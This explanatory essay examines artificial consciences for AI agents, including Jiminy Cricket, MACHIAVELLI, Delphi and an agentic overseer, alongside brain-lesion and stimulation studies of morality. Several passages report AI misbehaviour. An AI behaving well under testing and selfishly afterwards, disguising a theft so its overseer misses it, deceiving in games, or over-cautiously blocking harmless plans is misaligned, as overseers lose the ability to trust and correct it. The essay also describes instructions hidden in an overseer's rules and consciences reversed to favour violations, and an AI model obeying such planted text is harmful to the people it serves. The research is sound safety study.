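Berg answers this objection by pointing to progress in cognitive science, where mathematical models now describe how people learn to help others. A study he linked to reported a correlation of 0.44 between people's scores on an empathy questionnaire and how quickly they learned to act for someone else's benefit. When a reader brought up this result, Berg agreed that the sample was too small to take the exact figure seriously. A model of learning speed would also explain only a small part of human kindness.

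Byrnes answers this better by arguing that nobody needs to understand the whole brain. If the cortex is a general learning system, engineers can use a learning system of their own and copy only the reward circuits, which are small, evolutionarily old and partly shared with mice. He wants to be able to write these circuits out as readable pseudocode, a program in outline. It is far more believable that they could be written in readable form than that adult moral judgement could.

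But the circuits are useless without the feelings they respond to, and Byrnes concedes in his notes that nobody has a full working model of human emotions. He thinks a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, plus an enormous amount of interpretation, might provide one, but he has no quick way to get it.

The learning system also needs social experience to learn from. A reader of Berg's plan pointed out that we trust adults who have had 30 to 50 years of being judged by other people, bargaining with them and looking after them. Berg replied that very young children, and even chimpanzees, help others who are struggling, so experience must be refining something already there. That may well be so, but even with her drives, Mia learned to leave the cat alone only because her uncle minded. An AI with the same drives would also need many people to react to what it does, and engineers can't copy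 that experience from the hypothalamus.

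## The view that a software conscience needs no brain data

Much of the social experience such an AI would need already exists as text. People judge one another in novels, court reports, advice columns and online forums, and language models learn from such text. Some engineers therefore think nobody needs to find a moral region in the brain or copy inborn drives. They would train a language model to predict which acts people call wrong, attach it to the system that makes decisions, and use its predictions to rule out the worst options.

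This plan doesn't depend on the location, dedication or readability claims, because the engineers copy people's verdicts, not the brain process that produces them. It does need a version of the transfer claim, because a model trained on text must still produce good verdicts when connected to a system that acts.

### Jiminy Cricket

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues built an artificial conscience for software that plays text adventures, games in which the player types commands such as "open door" and reads what happens. They used 25 games from the 1980s publisher Infocom, which are a good test because they often reward bad behaviour. When experts played them through, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

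A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling every morally significant event. They graded harm to others from 1 to 3, with trespassing or lying as 1, theft or injury as 2, and killing a person as 3. The researchers used these labels to measure how the software behaved, not to train its conscience.

At each turn, the software does the following:

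1. GPT-2, a small early language model, reads the scene and proposes commands a player might type.
2. A second network, which learns from play, estimates how many points each command will eventually bring. This estimate is the command's value, Q.
3. The conscience receives each command as a short sentence beginning with "I", such as "I hit the cook." It is another language model, RoBERTa, which the researchers had trained on people's verdicts about everyday situations. It returns a score for how immoral the act sounds.
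4. If the score is above a threshold, the program subtracts a large penalty from the command's value.
5. The program picks a command at random, with odds that strongly favour high values.

The fourth step uses this formula:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ × 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the scene, a is the action, f(a) is the immorality score, τ is the threshold and γ is the penalty. The term in square brackets equals 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set γ at 10, which in practice bans the action. They set τ at 0.39, the level at which the conscience wrongly flagged 10% of harmless commands in a trial. The score depends only on the action, not on the scene.

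Suppose the player is in a castle kitchen, where the cook has the key to the pantry and has left a purse on the table. The numbers below are invented.

| Command | Q | Immorality score | Q′ | Odds without conscience | Odds with conscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the cook | 5.0 | 0.95 | −5.0 | 60% | under 0.01% |
| Take the purse | 4.2 | 0.30 | 4.2 | 27% | 67% |
| Ask the cook for the key | 3.5 | 0.03 | 3.5 | 13% | 33% |

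The program calculates the probability of each action by raising e to the power of its value and dividing the result by the sum of the results for all the actions. Without a conscience, the probability of hitting the cook is 148 ÷ (148 + 67 + 33), or about 60%.

The conscience has prevented the assault, but the most likely command is now a theft. "I take the purse" sounds harmless because it leaves out whose purse it is. The software got round its conscience without any cunning, because banning the most rewarding option promotes the next one, and a wrong that the conscience fails to detect may well be more rewarding than asking politely.

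In the real games, the conscience reduced the average harm score per session from 3.13 to 1.90, or 39%. (The researchers also report a 64% reduction, which doesn't match their tables.) Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the improvement, and in three of the 25 games the software behaved worse with the conscience than without it. Progress through the games hardly changed, falling from 3.68% to 3.64% of the available score.

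That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because software that gets through less than 4% of a game has little progress to lose. The experts' walkthroughs finished every game with few unnecessary wrongs, but still had an average harm score of 14.12. A conscience might therefore reduce a good player's progress far more than it reduced the progress of these poor players.

Hendrycks and colleagues also replaced the language model's verdicts with the students' own labels. Harm then fell to 0.13, while progress stayed at 3.52%. So the veto itself worked almost perfectly, and most of the harm that remained under the language model came from its mistaken verdicts. Those mistakes aren't surprising, since the model had answered only 63.4% of the questions correctly on a hard test of everyday morality.

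They also tried other designs. Subtracting a penalty in proportion to the score, instead of using a threshold, did worse on both harm and progress because the model's errors added noise to every decision. Taking half a point off the reward after each immoral act, instead of vetoing it beforehand, left a harm score of 1.26 even with the students' labels. A larger deduction might have done better, and a penalty that comes after the act can take the consequences into account.

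### From one conscience to many classifiers

In 2023 Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games in which the player chooses actions from a list. Each choice has labels that record wrongs such as killing, theft and deception, as well as gains in power. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) reproduces a scene in which Sir Percy Renfrew is aiming a rifle at the player when an ally makes him turn round. The player can shoot him, grab the rifle or sweep his legs from under him. Eliminating Renfrew is one of the game's goals, so software designed only to maximize its score will shoot.

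*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deception by AI systems, reports that software trained only on rewards achieved the most goals in these games and behaved the worst. GPT-4, then a leading language model, also showed a sharp trade-off between success and good behaviour.

Pan's group gave the reward-trained software a conscience similar to the one in Jiminy Cricket, and gave GPT-4 an ethical prompt, a paragraph telling it to be kind and humble and not to lie, steal or hurt anyone. The conscience improved behaviour in ten categories of wrongdoing and worsened it in three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. With the prompt, only deception became worse, and only slightly. GPT-4 behaved best when the prompt also told it not to care about the game's goals. Swoboda and Lauwaert ran no new experiments, but they used these results to argue that technology can embody moral values.

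The prompt therefore looks slightly better than the conscience, but the two were applied to different systems. Swoboda and Lauwaert suspect that the conscience did badly on deception because its training examples didn't clearly mark white lies as wrong, though they had no access to the data that would confirm this. If they are right, better examples could fix the problem.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested a new design on ten of the games. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of wrongdoing on other games, then attached it to software that had already learned to play. The table gives their averages, with a random player's violations set at 100.

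| Player | Ethical violations | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for points | 162 | 29.7% |
| Trained for points with a conscience | 106 | 27.7% |
| Trained for points, classifier added later with equal weight | 100 | 15.6% |
| Classifier in full control | 95 | 11.9% |
| Llama 2, a small language model | 104 | 12.8% |
| Llama 2 with an ethical prompt | 97 | 12.4% |
| Random player | 100 | 12.0% |

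The older conscience did fairly well in this comparison, removing most of the extra violations that the pursuit of points had caused while lowering the score by only two percentage points. The new classifiers removed a few more violations but halved the score. When a classifier chose every action, the software played no better than chance. A figure of 100 only matches a random player's, which is a low standard for moral behavior.

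The averages understate how well the classifiers worked, because each version of the software targeted only one kind of wrong. With the killing classifier in full control, the software killed half as often as the random player.

The new design mixes two sets of odds instead of imposing a ban:

P(a) = (1 − α) × P_game(a) + α × P_moral(a)

P_game is the probability that the game-playing software would choose an action, P_moral is the probability the classifier gives it, and α is the classifier's share of control. In the kitchen, the game-playing software has a 60% chance of hitting the cook. If α is 0.5, the chance can't fall below 30%, even if the classifier gives hitting the cook a probability of zero, whereas the ban in Jiminy Cricket reduced the chance almost to zero. This may partly explain why equal weighting achieved so little relative to its drawbacks.

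Mujtaba and colleagues also found that software they steered away from killing and physical harm tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to murder in the games. Most people would accept that exchange, but a set of separate classifiers includes no ranking of wrongs, so somebody has to supply one.

### Delphi's 1.7 million verdicts

Other researchers worked on the judge without attaching it to a game player. In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi on a website where anyone could type in an act and get a verdict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues later published a peer-reviewed study, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describing how they trained a language model on 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations.

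Delphi's developers took their method from a 1951 proposal by John Rawls, not from his comparison of justice with grammar. Rawls proposed that philosophers collect many people's judgements about many cases and look for patterns in them. Mikhail tried to express such patterns as a short list of rules. Delphi's patterns are spread across a network of 11 billion adjustable numbers, and nobody can simply read them off.

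Delphi often adjusts its verdict when a detail matters. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On examples outside its training data, it matched the human verdict 92.8% of the time. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without any sample verdicts in its prompt, and the older GPT-3 scored 82.8% with some. Both GPT models are now several generations old, so the gap is weak evidence about current models.

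Delphi also needed little moral training, reaching 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training examples. The researchers had started with a model trained on large amounts of ordinary text and then on common-sense questions. Delphi seems to have learned much of what it needed from that earlier training, which supports the engineers' claim that brain data is unnecessary.

But the 92.8% figure measures agreement with the people who supplied the verdicts, who were mostly educated white Americans. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi has pervasive biases and little awareness of other cultures, and they don't endorse the judgements in their collection. The collection also mixes morals with manners, because the researchers doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between them. An AI system that took all of these verdicts as commands might treat bad manners as a moral wrong.

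Delphi's answers can also depend on wording in ways that are hard to defend. Nautilus reported that Delphi called "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. If the same act gets a different verdict when it is described differently, whoever writes the descriptions has some control over the software's moral judgments.

Rawls later decided collecting judgements was not enough, because people can share a prejudice. He thought principles of justice should correct common judgements, and judgements should sometimes correct the principles. Jiang and colleagues want machines to combine verdicts and principles in a similar way, so somebody must choose the principles. A conscience copied from one adult's brain would have the same problem, and a collection of verdicts can at least come from people who disagree.

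### A superego for software agents

Many language models now work as agents, planning and carrying out tasks such as shopping or writing code. Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, built an overseer for such agents and named it after Freud's term for the part of the mind that upholds moral standards. They compare the superego with the vmPFC, citing imaging studies of guilt and moral judgement, but the comparison is only an illustration. Their overseer uses written rules and contains no brain data.

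A user chooses sets of rules, such as those for a vegan diet, Jewish dietary law or material suitable for schools, and decides how strictly each applies on a scale from 1 to 5. A basic set of safety rules applies to everyone. Suppose an agent is buying groceries for somebody with a severe nut allergy. Before the agent places the order, the overseer compares the agent's plan with the rules. The overseer can then let the plan go ahead, block it, suggest a change or ask the user.

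Watson and colleagues report that the overseer reduced harm scores by up to 98.3% on standard tests and, when used with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, refused every request in a set of harmful ones. These figures come from the product's developers. They mean little without the rate at which the overseer blocks harmless requests, because a program that refused everything would also refuse every harmful request.

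In one experiment, Watson and colleagues hid an absurd instruction among the rules: whenever a user raised a certain topic, the overseer was to make the agent write a poem about trees. At first the overseer obeyed. After users had activated the instruction several times in quick succession, it began to treat them as suspicious and refused. The researchers see something close to intuition in this. But after a one-sentence edit to the basic safety rules permitted such overrides, the overseer went back to ordering poems.

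When Watson and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the overseer, it often advised caution about plans that broke none of the user's rules. They traced this to OpenAI's apparent policy on revealing a model's private reasoning. An artificial conscience built from a commercial language model therefore also applies some of the rules of the company that made the model.

### Separate part or trained character?

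Hendrycks gives an evolutionary reason for an internal check. If AI systems compete for users, those that behave well during tests and selfishly afterwards may spread. Rewarding good behaviour won't eliminate them, because the rewards depend on what testers see. People have a similar problem with one another, and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks conscience evolved to stop people from doing things that others would punish. Conscience can restrain people even when nobody is watching. An artificial conscience could likewise keep blocking harmful actions after testing ends, as long as the system it restrains can't disable it. Hendrycks regards it as one safeguard among several.

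The comparison with evolution supports giving software a conscience more than it supports making that conscience a separate judge with no stake in the outcome. Human conscience restrains people in private, but the person who is tempted also decides whether the temptation is wrong, and people are good at finding excuses.

The companies that make chatbots have mostly tried to train good conduct into the whole model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers using written principles and learns from the corrections. Swoboda and Lauwaert say both methods have played a leading part in aligning language models with human standards. Developers hope that a model will acquire a decent character that shows in everything it does, so that it won't need a separate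 component to restrain it.

Watson and colleagues considered building their superego into a model in this way. This would simplify supervision because the model could plan and reflect on its plan in one pass. They chose a separate overseer mainly because it works with existing models, whereas training would take a lot of data and computing power.

A separate judge is also easier to test and reuse. An engineer can give the Jiminy Cricket conscience any sentence, check the score and, if it is wrong, train a better judge without retraining the player. The conscience was trained on descriptions of everyday life and still reduced harm in fantasy and detective games. Mujtaba's classifiers worked in games they were not trained on, and Watson's overseer can supervise models from other companies. Engineers can therefore move a judge from one system to another, so the transfer claim holds at least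 roughly for software judges. However, an engineer can find out that "I hit the cook" scores 0.95 but not why, because the judge is also a neural network.

The main disadvantage of a separate judge is its dependence on descriptions. In Hauser's trolley survey, Ned and Oscar each throw a switch, but Ned uses a man's body to slow the train and Oscar uses a heavy object. The Jiminy Cricket conscience would receive "I throw the switch" in both cases, so it would have to give both the same score. A longer description would help, but somebody would have to write it. Watson's overseer relies on the plans and reasoning that the agent produces, and an agent might describe a theft as a transfer of assets. The researchers accept that their overseer must be capable enough to recognise such misleading descriptions. A model with a well-trained character doesn't have this particular problem, because any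 information it has about the situation can affect its judgement directly.

A judge's occasional mistakes are also serious, because software that seeks points will repeat any profitable wrong the judge misses, as the player in the kitchen would keep taking purses. Mujtaba's classifiers detected about 90% of the wrongs they were meant to detect, which would be a good result only if the misses were random.

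Anyone who can install a conscience can probably remove or reverse it. Mujtaba and colleagues took players that had learned the games with a conscience and attached classifiers set to favour violations, which only requires changing a preference from 0 to 1 in the classifiers' formula. Killing, deception and intentional harm rose nearly to the levels of players that had never had a conscience, while theft, trespassing and unfairness rose much less. The researchers present this as useful because developers may need to undo training that taught the wrong values, but other people could use the same method to undo training that taught good ones.

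That experiment also shows a limit of trained character. The conscience had influenced these players throughout their training, but this did not protect them from a component added later. Developers have also found that further training on a narrow task can change a language model's behaviour much more broadly. Training makes good behaviour harder to remove in one piece, but doesn't make it permanent. For now, it seems sensible to train the whole model and use a separate judge to catch some of its failures, rather than rely on the judge alone.

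Neither arrangement amounts to a human conscience. Swoboda and Lauwaert use the philosopher James Moor's distinction between kinds of ethical agent. A cash machine acts honestly when it pays out the right amount, but it has no representation of honesty. An "explicit" ethical agent has an internal model of morality and uses it to rank its options. A "full" ethical agent would have consciousness, beliefs and desires, as a person does. Swoboda and Lauwaert claim only that AI systems can be explicit ethical agents, and the game experiments support no stronger claim.

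A cook who would never hit a colleague doesn't usually regard hitting as the best option and then subtract ten from its value. In the kitchen example, the Jiminy Cricket design applies a penalty but leaves the underlying value of hitting the cook at 5.0, higher than that of either other command. If somebody deletes the penalty, the chance of hitting the cook returns to 60%.

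## What brain damage and stimulation show

An engineer could find the conscience in the kitchen program by deleting lines of code until the player went back to hitting the cook. Injury and disease sometimes do something comparable to people's brains, and brain stimulation has smaller, temporary effects. These cases offer the best chance of showing that morality is located in a particular brain region. A scanner detects areas that are active during a moral judgement whether or not they affect the verdict, but if damage to an area changes the verdict, that area must have played a part in it.

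However, an area can matter to moral judgement without containing it, as a car's battery matters to its radio. The kitchen program's conscience, for example, receives each command as a short sentence. Deleting the code that writes those sentences would disable the conscience completely, and a careless engineer might conclude that the program's morals were stored in that code.

Researchers reduce this risk by checking what a patient can still do. The best support for the proposal would come from a patient who couldn't tell right from wrong but could still answer other questions that need as much emotion, foresight and understanding of people. A second patient, with damage elsewhere, would show the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it is their usual evidence that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. The best-known patients in research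 on morality are far from fitting this pattern.

### Phineas Gage and later patients

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod more than a metre long through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. He survived, but his doctor, John Harlow, wrote that a capable and well-liked man had become fitful, profane and unable to stick to a plan. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a review, calls the case a milestone that showed "unequivocally" that moral judgement requires particular brain systems.

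At most, Gage's case shows that a large injury to the front of the brain can change someone's character. Nobody tested his moral judgement. Harlow described his manners and reliability, and published the fullest account in 1868, eight years after Gage died. Nobody examined Gage's brain when he died, so researchers have had to estimate the damage from his skull, and they disagree about whether the rod injured one frontal lobe or both. Gage also spent several years driving stagecoaches in Chile, which suggests that he recovered a good deal.

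Later patients provide better evidence because doctors could examine them and image the damage. In 1991 Saver and Damasio described a man who had lost much of the vmPFC on both sides when surgeons removed a tumour. He did well on tests of moral reasoning and could suggest sensible ways out of awkward social situations, yet his finances and marriage had collapsed since the operation. The observation that people with vmPFC damage can still state the norms they break comes partly from his case. If the vmPFC stored moral rules, he should have lost his knowledge of them after the operation.

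Damage in infancy has a different effect. In 1999 Anderson and colleagues reported on two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Like people injured as adults, they behaved badly despite normal intelligence, and neither punishment nor treatment did much to change them. But they also did poorly on tests of moral reasoning, which people injured as adults did not. *The neurobiology of moral sense* puts the age limit for such effects at 16 years, though both of these patients were injured as babies.

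Two people are very few, but the contrast suggests that the damaged area helps a child acquire moral knowledge, which the brain then stores elsewhere. Byrnes's theory would predict something similar, since it separates the rewards that drive moral learning from what is learned. However, the two patients' trouble with learning wasn't specifically moral. They were also insensitive to the future consequences of their own decisions, including in a card game where only money was at stake. A child who doesn't learn from bad outcomes will have difficulty learning many things, and other people may simply notice the moral gaps most.

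### Six patients on the footbridge

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested judgement instead of behaviour. They gave written dilemmas to six people with damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 with none. The six were more willing than the others to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge, or of similar acts that kill one person to save several. Psychologists call these answers utilitarian, because utilitarianism judges an act by its total effect on everyone's welfare. They call the opposite answers deontological, after the view that some acts are wrong however much good they do.

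The patients' answers to other kinds of dilemma were normal. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such studies, gives tax fraud as an example of a topic on which people with this damage usually agree with everyone else. They differ from the majority when the dilemma is whether to personally inflict serious bodily harm on someone.

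A natural explanation is that the patients don't feel the usual horror at pushing someone. Measurements of skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly, support this. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people with stronger responses to these dilemmas are less likely to endorse the harm, and vmPFC patients show no such response before they endorse it.

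The same patients can also be too emotional. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who felt nothing and wanted money would accept even a small share. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that the vmPFC patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, and concludes that a simple loss of emotion can't explain both results. It also notes that the money was real, whereas the footbridge dilemma was hypothetical. These patients may feel too little about a death they only read about but too much when someone has just treated them unfairly.

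Damage to a region not usually associated with morality can also change moral judgments. The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, helps people remember events and picture scenes. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave similar dilemmas to patients with hippocampal damage on both sides of the brain. These patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save five, whereas patients with vmPFC damage are more likely to approve. The hippocampal patients were also more emotionally aroused during the task and said they had decided by instinct. Perhaps they couldn't picture the five survivors clearly enough for those lives to influence their decision.

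A change in verdicts after brain damage is not enough to show that morality is located in the vmPFC, since by that standard the evidence for the hippocampus would be nearly as strong. A more believable explanation is that people usually weigh their horror at the act against an imagined future in which the others live. Damage to either region disrupts this weighing, and the direction in which verdicts shift depends on whether the patient has lost the horror or the ability to imagine that future.

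### Greene's two processes

The psychologist Joshua Greene turned the idea of a balance into the dual-process theory of moral judgement. On this theory, a fast emotional process makes people averse to harming someone up close, and a slower reasoning process compares the lives saved and lost. In Denise's case, where she only has to switch the train to another track, the emotional response is fairly weak and reasoning determines the judgement. In the footbridge case the two processes conflict, and most people follow the emotional response.

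Greene and his colleagues based the theory on two brain-scanning experiments. In the first, from 2001, dilemmas that involved harming someone up close produced more activity in areas that researchers then linked to emotion, such as the medial prefrontal cortex. Other dilemmas produced more activity in areas linked to working memory. People were also slow to call the up-close harms appropriate, as if they had to overcome resistance. In the second, from 2004, the dlPFC was more active when people approved of an up-close harm than when they rejected it. The anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the midline that the researchers took to register conflict, was more active during difficult dilemmas than easy ones.

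According to the theory, Koenigs's patients push the man because the damage has weakened their emotional process, so their reasoning process meets little opposition. Critics argued that the patients should instead have become less utilitarian, because Greene had tied utilitarian reasoning partly to the front of the dlPFC and, on their reading, the damage included that area. Greene replied that the important damage was nearer the midline, where it had removed the emotional reaction. Without that reaction to overcome, he argued, the patients could manage without the front of the dlPFC, and another part of it was intact and could do the calculation.

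In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, the psychologists Philip Quinlan and Dale Cohen treat that reply as typical of how the theory has survived. In later versions of the theory, the vmPFC also combines emotional reactions with explicit rules into a verdict "all things considered". Seven years after the patient study, Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, found the area's exact function still underspecified. Quinlan and Cohen complain that the theory is flexible enough to accommodate almost any brain area that studies implicate.

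Their main objection is to the way researchers classify answers. Calling "push" a product of reasoning and "don't push" a product of emotion requires three assumptions:

1. Exclusivity: people use only these two processes.
2. Prescription: each process always favours the same answer.
3. Infallibility: neither process ever makes a mistake.

Suppose half of a group would pull the lever in the ordinary trolley case. Under all three assumptions, half of the group reasoned and half followed their feelings. Without the first assumption, everyone may have guessed, and without the third, everyone may have used the same process and got it wrong half the time. Experiments that rely on this classification can't also test it. Quinlan and Cohen add that the 2001 scans compared kinds of story, not answers, and so gave no evidence that approving and refusing engage different regions.

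The criticism of the classification is convincing, but the charge that the theory can't be falsified goes a little far. Greene would have had a hard time explaining why vmPFC patients were unusually reluctant to push the man, if that had been the result, though his reply to the critics suggests he might have managed it. The patients' actual result also doesn't depend on any label, because they approved of these killings more often than other people did, regardless of what they were thinking.

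Neither side's view supports the proposal to copy a moral region. In Greene's theory, the emotional and reasoning processes both also guide many non-moral choices. Quinlan and Cohen quote Greene's group as writing that many brain areas contribute to moral judgement but "none is devoted specifically to it".

### Different injuries, one network

Perhaps researchers should look for a network rather than a region. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, collected 17 cases of people who began to commit crimes after a brain injury or illness. The damage was in different places, including the medial prefrontal cortex and various parts of the temporal lobes. They then used scans of healthy people to identify other areas whose activity normally rises and falls with that of each damaged spot.

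All 17 injury sites were connected to the same brain network. This pattern of connections differed from those for injuries that cause four other neuropsychiatric conditions. Another 23 cases, in which the timing of the crimes was less certain, gave a similar result. The network included regions that other studies had linked to morality, valuing options and understanding other minds, but not those linked to self-control or empathy.

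This is the best lesion evidence for something like a moral network, and it explains how damage in such different places can have similar effects. But the patients were alike in having committed crimes, and Saver and Damasio's patient shows that behavior can deteriorate while moral reasoning stays normal. A network that affects whether people break the law may therefore not be the one they use to decide what is right. For example, someone might steal because the prospect of prison no longer worries him, which is a problem with foresight rather than moral judgment.

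The sample may also be unrepresentative. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that doctors tend to write up a single case when they find a link with a brain lesion, and that many people with similar damage and no criminal record have probably never appeared in a journal. The researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that they didn't yet know how well the network predicts crime, and that genes and circumstances are likely to matter too. Only a small proportion of people with damage in any of these areas become criminals.

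*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, published in 2026, gives some idea of how much behaviour varies among people with similar brain injuries. It found two patterns of injury among people who had become aggressive after brain damage. One centred on the vmPFC and closely resembled Darby's network. Of the 47 people with that pattern, 25 had reportedly committed crimes and 22 had no reported crimes.

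Damage may change moral behaviour even when it is not in a region that computes anything. Dolan (2025) describes research that linked new criminal behaviour, especially violence, to damage in the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that carries signals between the temporal and frontal lobes. If damaging this bundle changes how a person behaves, the relevant processing depends on at least two areas, and an engineer who copied only the damaged part would copy the connection between them without the processing.

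### Dementia and psychopathy

*Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, a 2025 dementia study, linked thinner frontal cortex to weaker aversion to harming others. It covered 23 patients with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, which often changes personality before it affects memory, and 20 with Alzheimer's disease. To measure harm aversion, the researchers had each patient make 82 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The patient always got the money, but the shocks were sometimes for the patient and sometimes for another person. The shocks were imaginary, and the researchers did not pretend they were real.

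The frontotemporal patients were less averse to harming others than the Alzheimer's patients. Relatives and other informants reported behaviour that risked breaking the law in 21 of the 23 frontotemporal patients and 4 of the 20 Alzheimer's patients. Across both groups, people who minded less about giving others shocks tended to break more rules, to be more callous and to show less concern for other people, but they were not more aggressive. Stealing and hitting may therefore have different causes, which would mean that antisocial behaviour, like morality, is not a single thing.

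The frontotemporal patients were also less averse to shocking themselves, by almost exactly the same amount. In other studies, people with this disease reacted less to losing money and to unpleasant smells. Someone who minds every kind of unpleasantness less will also mind other people's pain less, without having lost anything specifically moral. However, only aversion to harming others was related to thinning in the vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, which favours a more social explanation. But in an earlier scanning experiment with a similar task, activity near the same spot tracked the value of a choice only when the participant was the one being shocked. These two findings are hard to reconcile, and they may not both hold up, since the first comes from only 43 patients at a single clinic.

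Psychopathy raises the same question without an injury. Psychopaths are callous, manipulative and largely free of remorse, usually from an early age. If they lacked a moral faculty, they should make unusual moral judgements, but researchers have had trouble finding any consistent difference. In 2012 Koenigs and colleagues compared 24 psychopathic prisoners with 24 others. The psychopaths were readier to approve of harm at a distance, but only those with low anxiety were also readier to approve of harming someone up close for the greater good. Prisoners who know what the researchers want to hear may not answer honestly. Still, psychopaths seem to show that people can behave very badly with most of their moral judgement intact.

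In *The origins of evil*, Dugré and Potvin (2022) compared the lesions of 17 people who had become antisocial with 143 imaging studies of antisocial behaviour, which covered 5,913 people. They used 655 other lesions as a control. They made the comparison because a map of which areas are connected at rest doesn't show which mental processes an injury has disturbed, which is a fair criticism of Darby's method.

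### Interfering with healthy brains

Stimulation avoids some of these problems because researchers choose the brain region and the participant, and can compare the same brain with and without stimulation. *Cultivating conscience* repeats a description of repeated magnetic pulses as a "functional lesion", a way to test whether a region is necessary for a particular moral judgement.

Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ), a region that helps people work out what others believe and intend. In one experiment they stimulated the right TPJ before people read and judged a set of stories, and in another they stimulated it during each judgement. As a control, they stimulated a spot nearby. MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered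 ... by magnets* gives the example of a man who lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she crosses unharmed. With the right TPJ disrupted, people judged such failed attempts at harm more leniently. They seemed to give less weight to the man's intention and more to the fact that nobody got hurt.

The control site makes this strong evidence that the right TPJ affects moral verdicts, but it is weak evidence that the region produces them. People could still judge the man's conduct, but with less information about his state of mind, like a juror who had missed part of the testimony. Patients with vmPFC damage also tend to neglect intentions and judge by outcomes. Disrupting either of two distant regions can produce the same symptom, so the symptom alone doesn't show what either region does.

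Other experiments changed what people did rather than what they thought was right. Zhu and colleagues mention several in which stimulating the right TPJ or the dlPFC shifted choices between money and morality. In one, by Knoch and colleagues, disrupting the right dlPFC made people more willing to accept unfair offers in the ultimatum game, even though they still described the offers as unfair. The disruption separated moral judgement from action in healthy people within a single session, much as vmPFC damage does permanently.

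Results from stimulation through the scalp are harder to interpret. Yuan, Tabarak and colleagues (2017), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Affects Judgments*, had 64 people rate 42 pairs of pictures of moral violations before and after stimulation. Current that makes the medial prefrontal cortex more excitable raised both their moral ratings and their emotional arousal. The higher arousal could have caused the higher moral ratings, in which case the current might also have strengthened reactions to frightening pictures that showed no wrongdoing.

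All these tasks are artificial. *Cultivating conscience* quotes the assessment that the circumstances have been "largely contrived" and that nobody yet knows what the findings mean for real life. This matters less for the claim that morality is located in a brain region than it would for a treatment, since a region that affects contrived judgements must still do something, but it makes the region's function harder to identify.

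### Hypocrisy and the vmPFC

The experiment behind the Nautilus headline about where morality lives measured judgement and conduct in the same people. Liu, Zhang and 12 co-authors published it in *Cell Reports* as *Moral inconsistency is based on the vmPFC’s insufficient representation across tasks* (2026). According to PsyPost, 58 people lay in a scanner and had to help a learner identify a hidden number on a card. They could report the number honestly or lie, and lying paid more. They then watched somebody else play the same game and rated that player's choices from extremely immoral to extremely moral.

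The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to profit and to honesty in each task. Profit strongly influenced participants' own behavior, but only honesty affected how they rated the other player. On this measure, participants were morally inconsistent if they lied for money and then condemned the other player for lying.

The vmPFC showed similar patterns of activity in both tasks in consistent people, but not in inconsistent people. When inconsistent people made their own choices, their vmPFC also had weaker connections to areas that deal with rewards and with ethical rules. AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists, reports that the region was less active in these people too.

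The scans alone can't show that the vmPFC makes people consistent. People who care about honesty in both tasks are thinking about similar things in both, so we would expect similar brain activity whatever the cause of their honesty. The researchers therefore recruited another 52 people, stimulated the vmPFC in half of them, and gave the other half a sham treatment. All 52 then did both tasks.

Reports of the result contradict each other. PsyPost and the publisher's press release say that real stimulation widened the gap between what people did and what they judged right, making them more hypocritical. Nautilus says it made them more consistent. PsyPost's version is probably correct, because it matches the press release and explains the method properly. Nautilus says the researchers applied a magnetic field, but temporal interference uses electric currents. Either result would show that the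 vmPFC affects moral consistency, but only the Nautilus version would give any hope that stimulation could reduce hypocrisy.

PsyPost overstates the result when it says the experiment proved that the vmPFC directly controls moral consistency. The experiment compared stimulation with sham treatment, so it can't show that stimulating another deep area would have had less effect. *Stimulating the Right Temporoparietal Junction with tDCS Decreases Deception in Moral Hypocrisy* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2017) had already reported that stimulating a quite different area reduced a related kind of deception. The participants were also all Chinese adults playing one game about money, and some may have been lying as a deliberate strategy rather than failing to apply their principles.

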